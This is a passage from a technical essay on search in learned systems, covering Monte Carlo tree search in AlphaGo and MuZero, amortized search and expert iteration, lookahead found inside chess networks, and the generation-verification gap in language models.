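Looping also doesn't require comparing candidates. *From Growing to Looping* finds that looping leads language models to refine their understanding step by step, which a network can do with a single draft. A search program usually stores the best candidate it has found, so a later, worse candidate can replace it only if the evaluator scores the worse one higher. Many looped transformers instead pass on only their latest state. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026)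 finds that such networks can reach a solution and then overwrite it in later loops, and proposes a way of connecting the loops that preserves it.

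## What engineers found when they combined separately learned parts

Engineers can avoid the limits of a single pass by writing the search loop as ordinary code that calls a trained network as often as needed. They have tested many such combinations in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent receives or learns a world model. The best-known examples are DeepMind's programs for Go, chess and Atari games, which all use Monte Carlo tree search.

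### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures. The root is the current state, and each branch is an action that leads to a predicted state with branches of its own. Most games are too large for a complete tree. In Go, a position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). The search therefore adds one state at a time, mostly along the branches that have scored well so far.

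For every action a in every state s of the tree, the program stores three numbers. N(s,a) counts how often it has explored the action, and Q(s,a) is the average score from those visits. P(s,a) is a prior probability that a policy network gives the action before the program has explored it. One round of the search is called a simulation, and in recent versions it has four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the root, the program follows the highest-scoring action in each state until it reaches one that it hasn't tried.
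2. Expansion: the world model predicts the state that this action leads to, and the program adds the state to the tree.
3. Evaluation: the evaluator scores the new state, and the policy network gives prior probabilities for the actions available there.
4. Backup: the program adds the new score to the average of every action on the path and raises each count by 1.

The selection step uses a formula called PUCT:

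$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\right]$$

The first term favours actions that have scored well, the second favours actions with a high prior probability and few visits, and c sets the balance between them. After the last simulation, the program usually plays the action with the most visits. AlphaGo's designers preferred this to playing the action with the highest average score because one unusual score affects the visit count less.

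Suppose the robot is back at the junction, where left, straight on and right lead to places worth 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5. Its poor policy gives these directions prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let c be 1.25, and assume for simplicity that every visit to a direction returns the value of the place it leads to. All three scores start at 0, so the program breaks the tie in favour of left, which has the highest prior. The table shows the scores before some of the later simulations.

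| Simulation | Left | Straight on | Right | Program explores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.13 | Left |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.18 | Left |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.22 | Straight on |
| 5 | 0.58 | 1.08 | 0.25 | Straight on |
| 13 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.43 | Left |

After 20 simulations, the program has explored left 5 times, straight on 15 times and right 0 times. It drives straight on, so the search has corrected the policy's mistake. But it wouldn't explore right until the 40th simulation. If the charger had been just around the right-hand corner, a search of 20 simulations would have missed it.

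### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Aske Plaat explains in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) that scientists never found successful hand-written rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn their knowledge of the game. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional player on the full board without a handicap. To build it, engineers first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. They trained a copy of this network further by reinforcement learning, in games against its own earlier versions. Then they trained a value network to predict who would win when the improved policy played itself. They wrote the tree search by hand and used the rules of Go as the world model.

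Without search, the policy improved by reinforcement learning won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move, and more than 80% against the original, human-trained policy. Yet AlphaGo played better when the human-trained policy supplied the prior probabilities for its search. Silver and colleagues suggest this may be because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

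A network's speed also mattered more inside the search than when it played alone. A larger policy network, which averaged its output over eight rotations and reflections of the board, won 69% of games against AlphaGo's standard policy when neither used search. When both used AlphaGo's search, the larger network won only 5%. It took about 55 milliseconds per evaluation, compared with 5 for the standard policy, which probably left time for far fewer simulations. So a part that performs better alone can perform worse in combination, even when nothing is wrong with the other parts.

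AlphaZero no longer needed human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that outputs move probabilities and a value. The network starts from random weights and learns from games the program plays against itself, with the search results as training targets for its move probabilities. The designers still supplied the rules and the search. In chess, AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

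MuZero learned the world model as well. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three uses that AlphaZero made of the rules during search: predicting the next position, listing the legal moves and recognizing the end of the game. MuZero replaces these with a network, although the program still checks which moves are legal in the actual position. One function turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A second predicts the next hidden state and the reward from a hidden state and an action. A third computes a policy and a value from a hidden state.

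| | AlphaGo | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Rules of Go | Rules of each game | Learned |
| Evaluator | Learned, plus quick simulated games | Learned | Learned |
| Policy prior | Learned from human games | Learned from self-play | Learned from its own play |
| Search procedure | Written by hand | Written by hand | Written by hand |

Training adjusts all of MuZero's functions together. It takes a stretch of real play, feeds the actions into the model one after another, and compares the predictions at each step with what happened and with the results of the search:

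$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\ell^{(k)}_{\text{reward}} + \ell^{(k)}_{\text{value}} + \ell^{(k)}_{\text{policy}}\right]$$

Here k is the number of steps ahead, and each ℓ measures one kind of prediction error. The full loss also has a small penalty on large weights. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also beat the previous best Atari agent, which had no world model, in 42 of 57 games.

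In Go, MuZero's learned model worked as well for search as the true rules, even when the program searched for 10 seconds per move after training with searches of about 0.1 seconds. In Atari games, performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues think the model may have been less accurate for Atari than for Go.

### When an accurate model misleads a search

Engineers often train a world model separately to make accurate predictions, and then search with it. A model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about the few predictions that decide which action is best. Suppose two models each make 1,000 predictions for a robot in a building with a staircase. One is wrong 50 times, always about which of two similar floor tiles the robot will reach. The other is wrong only 10 times, but always at the top of the stairs, where it predicts level floor, so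 searching with it will send the robot down the stairs.

In 2020, Nathan Lambert and colleagues found that better one-step predictions did not reliably lead to better control, a problem they named objective mismatch. Training minimizes prediction error, but search depends on the model to rank candidate actions correctly.

One response is to train the model only for its use in planning. A model M̂ is value-equivalent to the real environment M if, for every policy π and value function v in some chosen sets,

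$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat M,\pi}\left[r + \gamma v(s')\right] = \mathbb{E}_{M,\pi}\left[r + \gamma v(s')\right]$$

The model only has to predict the sum of the expected reward and the discounted value of the next state correctly. In the earlier door example, pushing was worth 0.41. Pushing a door that opened more often, but onto a less valuable room, was also worth 0.41. A model that mistook one door for the other would be good enough for deciding whether to push, until someone moved the charger and the values changed.

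MuZero's loss follows this principle because it never requires the model to reproduce an observation. Much of what the model learns about the future comes from predicting values, so it depends on the evaluator during training. This supports the joint-requirement claim in one respect, since a model trained this way could not have developed before there was a reward, value or policy to predict. But the model and the evaluator both started from random weights and improved together.

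Errors can also compound when a search applies a model to its own predictions. Suppose each prediction adds a new error of ε, and the environment multiplies any existing error by g. After k steps the total error is

$$e_k = \varepsilon\,\frac{g^k - 1}{g - 1}$$

If each prediction adds 1 centimetre of error and the existing error is multiplied by 1.2 at every step, the total error is about 7 centimetres after five steps and 1.9 metres after twenty. If the multiplier is 0.8, as it might be for a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, the error never exceeds 5 centimetres. Chaining predictions also feeds the model its own slightly wrong outputs, which it may not have seen as inputs in training. MuZero's training reduces this problem by feeding predictions back into the model for five steps, but its searches can go deeper than that.

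### Where MuZero benefits from search

MuZero uses search to produce training targets, to choose actions while collecting experience, and to choose actions after training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested these uses separately. They trained variants on eight tasks: three in simulated physics, two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man called Minipacman, Sokoban, and Go on a 9×9 board. They scaled the scores so a randomly initialized policy got 0% and full MuZero got 100%.

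| Full search for learning targets | Full search for collecting data | Search after training | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The agent in the top row still looked one step ahead with its model to compute learning targets, which is similar to learning action values. Adding deeper search for the targets raised the median by 21.8 points, adding search for data collection raised it by 20, and adding both raised it by 43.6, close to the sum. Each use of search seems to have helped without the other, although medians across such different tasks are a rough guide.

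This is good evidence that a little search helps and more search helps more, but it is weaker evidence about whether search needs all three parts. Even the agent in the top row had a world model, an evaluator and a way to compare actions, so the experiment did not measure the benefit of any one part without the others.

Search after training made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, one of the physics tasks. In a separate comparison without Go, it added 7.4 points overall. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the number used in training. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the true simulator, larger searches still gained only about 2 points, so errors in the model can't fully explain why longer searches helped so little. By the end of training, the policy may already have learned most of what it could gain from search.

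Agents that searched only two steps ahead during training also performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that MuZero could learn an effective policy in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with just six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions.

Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether search helps in new situations. They trained Minipacman agents on up to 100 mazes and tested them on others. Searching with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. The true simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores still levelled off far below those of agents trained on the test mazes. Even with a perfect world model, a value function and a policy that did not generalize still limited search.

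### Parts that work only near one policy

In another test, Hamrick and colleagues changed only the search method, replacing Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action before looking deeper and ignores the policy's prior probabilities. Performance collapsed even with the true simulator, so the fault had to lie in the value function. In Sokoban, which has five actions, a search of five steps tries each action once and picks the one with the highest value. This did much worse than following the policy without search.

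The value function had learned mainly from states the policy visits. Its errors were probably largest for actions the policy rarely takes, and a search that compares all actions equally picks whichever one the value function overestimates most. Monte Carlo tree search seldom explores those actions because their prior probabilities are low.

MuZero's world model has a similar weakness. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and play the Atari game Breakout. They used each agent's model to predict the total reward from a sequence of actions, and compared the prediction with the true total. Predictions one or two steps ahead were accurate, but errors grew with the number of steps, even for actions the agent itself would choose. Errors were also larger for sequences the agent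 was less likely to choose.

A learned model's errors on unfamiliar policies limit how far an agent can improve by searching. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. If a model doesn't rate a much better policy above the current one, a deeper search with that model won't find it.

He and colleagues tested search with a learned model after giving all actions equal prior probabilities and replacing the value network with random sequences of actions inside the model. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and worked only partly in Cart Pole. The same search did much better with the true simulator. When the researchers restored the policy's prior probabilities, searching with the learned model beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

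In MuZero, the policy therefore directs the search toward good actions, as in AlphaZero, and also keeps it among actions for which the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed the second effect by showing that prediction errors were smaller for sequences explored with the policy's priors than for those explored with equal priors. They speculate that MuZero may succeed less because of planning than because including a model helps its network represent policies and values better.

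A world model and an evaluator that work well together can fail with a different selection mechanism. The same problem would arise if training had built the parts for other purposes, because a newly added comparison of actions would depend on the evaluator's estimates for actions it had learned little about. The problem is smaller if the comparison initially stays close to the existing policy. A network that compares only its two most likely actions can gain from search while its evaluator is still unreliable for the rest.

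### Dreamer and TD-MPC

Engineers have also combined the parts in ways that rely less on a large search. Dreamer agents train their policy and evaluator entirely on imagined experience. Their world model learns to reconstruct the agent's observations and predict rewards, and the finished policy acts without looking ahead. In 2025 the developers reported in *Nature* that one version had learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, which requires a long sequence of steps, without human demonstrations. They also found that the model's features depended more on the reconstruction loss than on predicting rewards and values. This is the opposite of MuZero's design, and it means a useful world model can develop mostly without guidance from an evaluator.

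TD-MPC2, which Nicklas Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches when it acts. It controls simulated robots, whose joints can move by any amount, so it can't list every action. Instead, it samples several hundred sequences of three actions and scores each one by its predicted rewards plus the evaluator's estimate of the final state's value. It then samples new sequences near the best ones and repeats this a few times. The agent carries out only the first action before planning again. Because it predicts only three steps ahead, errors have little time to compound, and the evaluator estimates the rewards after that.

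The parts can still fail to match. In 2025 Haotian Lin and colleagues reported that agents of this kind persistently overestimate values. The agent learns from actions the planner chose, but its value function estimates what would happen if the learned policy acted alone. That policy may choose actions the planner never tried, and the agent has no data to correct its estimates of their value. Lin and colleagues reduced the overestimation by keeping the policy closer to the planner's choices, which improved performance most on complex humanoid robots.

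### What the engineers supplied

In these programs, parts were useful before the others were complete. AlphaGo's policy was strong without search, six simulations per move were enough to help MuZero learn, and a world model that was wrong about most unfamiliar actions still improved decisions near the existing policy. Crude parts gave some of the benefit, as in the formula for the gain from choosing the best of N.

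These systems provide much less evidence about whether gradient descent would build a search by itself. Engineers wrote the complete selection loop before training began. In the three-factor loss, this corresponds to fixing c at 1, which lets the other two parts develop much faster. The engineers also gave each learned part its own target, such as the observed reward or the winner of the game. A network that had to develop its own search would get such targets only if they were part of its task.

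The hand-written loop also does things that are hard for a network to do in one pass. It calls the same evaluator hundreds of times, stores every result, and returns to an earlier branch when a later one scores poorly. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games, far more rounds of evaluation than a transformer can fit into one pass.

Guez and colleagues came closer to learning the selection mechanism. Their MCTSnet keeps the outline of Monte Carlo tree search but replaces its formulas with small networks. One network selects which branch to explore, another determines what information to pass back up the tree, and a third produces the final choice. The researchers used gradient descent to train all the networks to predict the right move in Sokoban, using examples from a conventional search with about 2,000 simulations per move.

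With 25 simulations, MCTSnet solved 84% of new Sokoban levels. A conventional search with a learned value function solved about 30%, and one that also used a learned policy and a rule like PUCT solved about 65%. To check that MCTSnet was using its predictions, the researchers trained another version whose simulator always returned the current state. This version solved fewer levels.

Gradient descent can improve a selection mechanism once a working one exists. MCTSnet already performed reasonably when it chose branches at random, because the rest of the network could learn from whatever states the simulations reached. Training could then gradually improve the choice of branches, with a benefit at each stage. But the engineers had supplied a perfect simulator, a memory for the tree and the order of the steps, so the experiment doesn't test whether training would have produced any of these.

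## Policies trained to reproduce the results of search

MCTSnet learned from moves that a conventional search had chosen, but it still ran its own search before each decision. A network can also learn to output the chosen move directly. Researchers call such a policy amortized search, because most of the computation happens during training and each later decision takes little. If amortization works well enough, a network could act like a search program without containing a world model, an evaluator or a selection mechanism.

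### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, described a training method called expert iteration. It has a fast policy network, the apprentice, and a slow tree search, the expert, which uses the apprentice's move probabilities to decide which branches to explore. Each round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a set of positions.
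2. The expert searches from each of these positions.
3. Gradient descent trains a new apprentice to predict the results of the searches.
4. The new apprentice replaces the old one inside the search, which makes the expert stronger.

The training target can be the move the expert chose, or the share of visits that the search gave to each move. With visit shares, the loss for a position s is

$$L = -\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

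where N(s) is the total number of visits and π(a|s) is the probability the apprentice gives to move a.

The robot's search at the junction explored left 5 times, straight on 15 times and never right. Its original policy chose these directions with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for an average value of 0.38. If the policy learns to match the search's proportions exactly, its probabilities become 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and the average rises to 0.58. A second search of 20 simulations, guided by the new policy, explores straight on 19 times and left once. After training on that result, the robot averages 0.68 without searching, close to the 0.70 it would get by always choosing the best direction.

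In the example, the first search never explored right, so the policy learned never to turn right, and later searches guided by it would never try that direction either. Anthony and colleagues avoided this problem by making their search try every available move at least once. DeepMind independently developed the same training method for AlphaGo Zero, which adds random noise to the policy's probabilities at the root of the search tree.

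The policy learns to reproduce only the share of visits that the search gave each move. The search also predicted states, scored them and returned to earlier branches, but the training target includes none of this. In experiments by Anthony and colleagues, the result of a 10,000-simulation search fitted into less than a kilobyte.

Those experiments used Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain of stones. Before starting the full loop, the researchers tested imitation alone, using a search that scored positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. They trained one network on the chosen moves and another on the visit shares. Both failed to predict the search's move about 47% of the time, but the network trained on visit shares played about 50 Elo points better. Elo ratings measure playing strength; a lead of 100 points corresponds to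 an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 to 91%. Visit shares contain more information because they show when two moves were almost equally good, so that confusing them would matter little.

After training on 300,000 more positions from games it played itself, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. When the researchers used the network to guide the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided version. An unguided search with twice as many simulations would have won only 56%. As the researchers repeated the cycle of imitating the search and using the network to guide it, later networks comfortably beat earlier searches, so a policy that imitates search can surpass the searches it first learned from.

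### Direct and amortized optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* generalizes the difference between the expert and the apprentice. A direct optimizer chooses an action by assessing what particular courses of action would achieve. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from situations to solutions. If U(s,a) is how well action a does in state s, direct optimization computes

$$a^{*}(s) = \arg\max_a U(s,a)$$

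afresh for every state. When a direct optimizer supplies the solutions, amortized optimization instead finds the weights φ that best reproduce them over a set of training states D:

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\min_{\varphi} \sum_{s \in D} \ell\left(f_\varphi(s),\, a^{*}(s)\right)$$

Here f is the network and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. After training, the network only has to compute f(s). Expert iteration alternates between search and training, because training on the results of a search improves the policy, which then improves the next search.

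The distinction concerns how the policy was produced, so it doesn't determine what f computes. The function could be a large collection of learned responses, or it could itself predict and compare the results of several actions. In the second case, amortized optimization would have produced a direct optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer.

### Chess from a single evaluation

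Chess is a demanding test of amortization because almost every game soon reaches positions that nobody has recorded. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to score positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each of about 530 million positions. This produced 15.3 billion action values and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The researchers then trained transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters to predict the scores.

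They also compared three training targets. An action-value network takes a position and a move and predicts Stockfish's score for that move. The program around it scores every legal move and plays the best. A state-value network scores only positions, so the program must use the rules of chess to work out where each move leads. With this network, the program runs a one-step search that has a world model, an evaluator and a selection mechanism. Behavioural cloning trains a network to output Stockfish's best move and uses no scores. The table gives results for the 9-million-parameter network, with Elo ratings relative to behavioural cloning.

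| Training target | Puzzles solved, same games | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State value | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Behavioural cloning | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Each position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games provide about 30 times as many action values as state values. When every network learned from 40 million examples, the advantage of action values over state values disappeared. A learned function had replaced the explicit one-step prediction without reducing playing strength, as it did for the robot with action values. Behavioural cloning remained about 250 points behind, probably because the best move alone gives no information about how good the others are. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, which is consistent with the advantage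 of visit shares in Hex.

The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there, but only 2,299 against other programs. In a tournament it was about 400 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because their ratings depend so heavily on the opponents. Chess masters who examined the network's games found that in most of its losses to programs, it lost because of a single tactical mistake in that game.

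Some weaknesses came from playing each position without a plan. When the network predicted a winning chance near 100% for several moves, it might alternate between different ways to win and never finish the game. The researchers had to use Stockfish to choose among the top moves in such positions. The network also did not receive earlier positions as input, so it could not plan to avoid a draw by repetition.

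Later networks are stronger. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network that learned from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The network can play without search, but versions of Leela that use it inside a search have finished ahead of Stockfish in tournaments. So a better amortized policy has not made search unnecessary at the highest level.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* argues that imitating search is not the best way to train a policy that will play without it. Visit counts record how often a search explored each move, which is only a noisy guide to the move that wins most often when the network plays the rest of the game without search. For example, a sacrifice may be correct only for a player who can find a precise continuation. The paper instead trains the policy on the results of its own games, played without search.

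### How much search still adds

Ruoss and colleagues also measured how well AlphaZero's and Leela's networks play with and without search. The middle column shows results for a one-step search that tries every legal move and picks the one with the best predicted value.

| Engine | Policy alone | Value network, one step | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

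Both policies had learned from search results, yet search still added 693 rating points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela. Even looking one move ahead was better than following the policy. Larger searches add more, with diminishing returns. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a rating of 1,658 for a policy alone and 3,251 for the same network with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points.

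More training can replace some of this search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes to play Hex, saved them at many stages of training, and tested a selection with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. On a 9×9 board, ten times the training compute could cut the search compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15. If a network needs 225 nodes per move, one with ten times the training compute would match it with about 15, and one with a hundred times would match it with about one, which means playing from the policy alone.

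Jones had expected a little computation during play to replace much more computation during training, so this near-equal exchange was a surprise. The suggested explanation is that search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve the policy for every position that might arise. Training is therefore the better use of computation when the policy will make many decisions, and search is better when it will make few. Much of the training computation was search, since these agents ran a 64-node search for every move of their training games. The exact exchange rate may be specific to a small game in which the best networks had reached perfect play.

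### Whether a fixed budget favours direct policies

In Jones's experiments, an engineer could choose how much computation to spend on each move, whereas Vendrov's argument against internal search concerns a network with a fixed budget for each decision. The argument starts with human programmers, who usually want short programs. A search is often the shortest program that solves a problem exactly. For example, a program that sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order takes only a few lines of code, but it could run for longer than the age of the universe.

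Gradient descent, by contrast, trains a network with a fixed number of weights and layers, so it gains little from finding a shorter description and can't make the network run for longer. If a 100-layer network runs ten rounds of search, each round has only ten layers for prediction and scoring, while a direct policy can use all 100 to choose its move. Vendrov concluded that gradient descent would more often produce a diffuse collection of heuristics than search.

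The chess measurements allow a rough comparison between using extra time for a larger network and using it for search. In the tests by Ruoss and colleagues, the 270-million-parameter network took about four times as long per move as the 9-million-parameter one and played 274 points better, or about 140 points per doubling of time. Leela with search took 27 times as long as its policy alone and played 566 points better, or about 120 per doubling. Neither use of time was clearly better.

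A comparison in *CHSM8* (2026) favours direct policies. ChessLFM gained about 310 points from its own search, which took 30 times as long per move. Without search, the 9-million-parameter network from Ruoss and colleagues was still 400 points stronger and took about a hundredth of the time. These comparisons all involve external search programs, which can call the same network repeatedly. A search inside a single pass can't do this, so it would probably gain less from the same amount of computation.

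Direct policies lose their advantage in randomized mazes, which Vendrov treated as an exception, because these mazes have no shortcuts for a policy to store. Chess is a less extreme case. A player can use the same tactical pattern in thousands of positions, but a single unusual detail can make the pattern fail.

Critics also replied that search can pursue new objectives. If someone moves the charger into the left corridor, a robot that searches needs only new values to turn left at once, but its amortized policy will still go straight 95% of the time until it has learned from new searches. This is an advantage, but training rewards it only if the objective varies during training. For example, a network that always plays chess to win doesn't reduce its training loss by also being able to play to lose.

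Part of the disagreement was about the word "search". Vendrov meant a process that evaluates many candidates, while some critics meant any general method of turning an objective into a plan. Vendrov doubted that AlphaZero's policy network searched, although it had learned to imitate a search. One critic thought it was probably the clearest example of a current system that searched.

### Testing for lookahead inside a policy

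A network that plays good moves isn't necessarily searching, since a policy that picks moves directly could play the same ones. One possible test is to let the network compute for longer. Its moves could improve if it is searching, because it could consider more candidates, but they shouldn't improve if it is recalling stored answers. This test works only for networks that can run for a variable time, and improvement wouldn't prove that a network searches, because one that gradually refines a single draft would also improve.

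Researchers can also test a policy in situations unlike those in training. In Fischer random chess, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. The 9-million-parameter network's rating fell from 2,054 in ordinary chess to 1,539 in this version, which suggests that the network relied heavily on familiar positions. This evidence is not conclusive, because search with a learned evaluator can also fail in unfamiliar positions, as Hamrick's maze experiments showed.

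Changing the objective would be more informative. An engineer can make an ordinary chess program play to lose by reversing the sign of its evaluator's scores. If a network searches internally, changing its evaluator should likewise redirect all its plans, but researchers would first have to find that evaluator.

The most direct method is to look for representations of future states and interfere with them. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did this with Leela's policy network, which had learned from the searches of an earlier Leela model. The network is a 15-layer transformer with separate activations for each square of the board. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved in a single pass but a weaker version could not. In many of these puzzles, the player sacrifices a piece on the first move, the opponent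 captures it on the second, and the player makes a decisive move on the third.

They tested whether the network used information about the third move when it chose the first:

- They ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the activations of one square from that run into its run on the original puzzle. At layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged only 0.55.
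- They found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting that one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.
- They trained a simple probe to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

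These results show that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose its current move, at least in difficult positions that it solves. Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several, so they claimed to have found lookahead but not search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that a chess network compares lines of play. In 609 puzzles with two plausible lines, interfering with the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also used a probe to find traces of moves up to the seventh ahead, although the probe predicted the seventh move poorly and the results varied greatly with the type of position. The evidence of comparison comes closer to showing a selection mechanism, but it doesn't show that the network scores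 predicted positions and keeps the best.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that the network doesn't always act on its lookahead. The researchers read out the move the network would have chosen at each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move appeared at an intermediate layer but was replaced by another in the final output. Signs of lookahead were still present in these puzzles. Most of the correct moves were checks or captures, but in 68% of the puzzles the network played a quiet move. When the researchers adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 72% of these puzzles.

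When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average, so the training target did not cause the policy's errors. Leela's network also has a value output, which shares most of its layers with the policy. In 97% of the puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. Even a one-step search using the value output would usually have preferred the correct move. The policy has lookahead, and the network has a good evaluator, but the policy does not consistently use the two together.

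### What amortization moves into training

In all these systems, the policy can act without an external search because it was trained on the results of an earlier one. In Hex, the first expert used the rules as its world model, random games as its evaluator and a handwritten procedure for selection. Stockfish supplied all three parts for Ruoss and colleagues, and an earlier version of Leela supplied them for the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. Amortizing search removes the need to run the three parts at every decision, but training still requires them.

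The claim that learned search needs a world model, an evaluator and a selection mechanism together is weak for a policy trained to reproduce search results. The search provides a target for every position, so each useful pattern can lower the loss even if the network has no internal search. These targets may also help lookahead develop gradually. Some target moves depend only on an immediate capture, others on the opponent's reply, and others on a long combination, so predicting one move ahead can lower the loss before the network can predict three. A similar mixture of easy and hard problems helped small transformers learn to plan further ahead. Gradual development is a plausible explanation for Leela's lookahead, but Jenner and colleagues analysed only the finished network.

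Under the three-factor loss, a good direct response should stop search from developing. Leela's network also complicates this prediction, because it has both strong direct responses and some lookahead, perhaps because those responses never removed the error in tactical positions. However, the network did not have to discover an evaluator during training, since engineers trained its value output separately to predict the result of the game.

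A policy that imitates a fixed expert is also limited by that expert. Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained in this way is unlikely to do much better than the engine that labelled its data. Expert iteration can keep improving because it builds a stronger expert in every round, but each new expert still needs a way to predict the results of moves and a way to evaluate those results.

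## Whether trained models judge better than they generate

Language models can both write answers and judge them, so we can use them to test whether training produces an evaluator before it produces a search. The generation-verification gap is how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them. If a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones, it already has an evaluator that a selection mechanism could use.

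### Measuring the gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model's own judgement improves its answers. The model answers each question many times and judges every answer, and a program discards the answers the model rejects. The gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus that of all the answers.

Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are right, and that it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it accepts 24 right and 21 wrong, so about 53% of the accepted answers are right and the gap is 23 points. In general, if p is the share of right answers, and the judge accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate e, then filtering raises accuracy to

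$$p' = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)e}$$

The gap is positive whenever t is greater than e, so even a crude judge helps a little. A judge that accepts 55% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones would raise accuracy from 30% to 32%.

If the model were right 90% of the time, the first judge would raise its accuracy to 96%, a gap of 6 points, because at most 10 points could be gained. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. The relative gap is 33% in the first case (23 out of 70) and 60% in the second (6 out of 10). The judge is equally good in both cases, so a growing relative gap doesn't prove that a model's judgement has improved.

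### Where the gap appears

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from several families of base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained little or nothing from most ways of judging the answers. When the models reasoned before scoring each answer from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining, but the absolute gap showed no such trend.

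The researchers also had models judge each other's answers, to separate judging from generating. With the same generator, larger judges brought larger improvements. Larger generators improved less under the same judge, because their mistakes were harder to detect. Judgement therefore improves with scale, even in models that nobody has trained specifically to judge.

A model may struggle to check a solution even when the check is simple. Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen-2 family on small Sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution only requires looking for repeated digits. Models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing from judging their solutions, while the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 9% to 26% after filtering. The researchers suspect that the smaller models' training text contained a lot of checked mathematics but little checked Sudoku.

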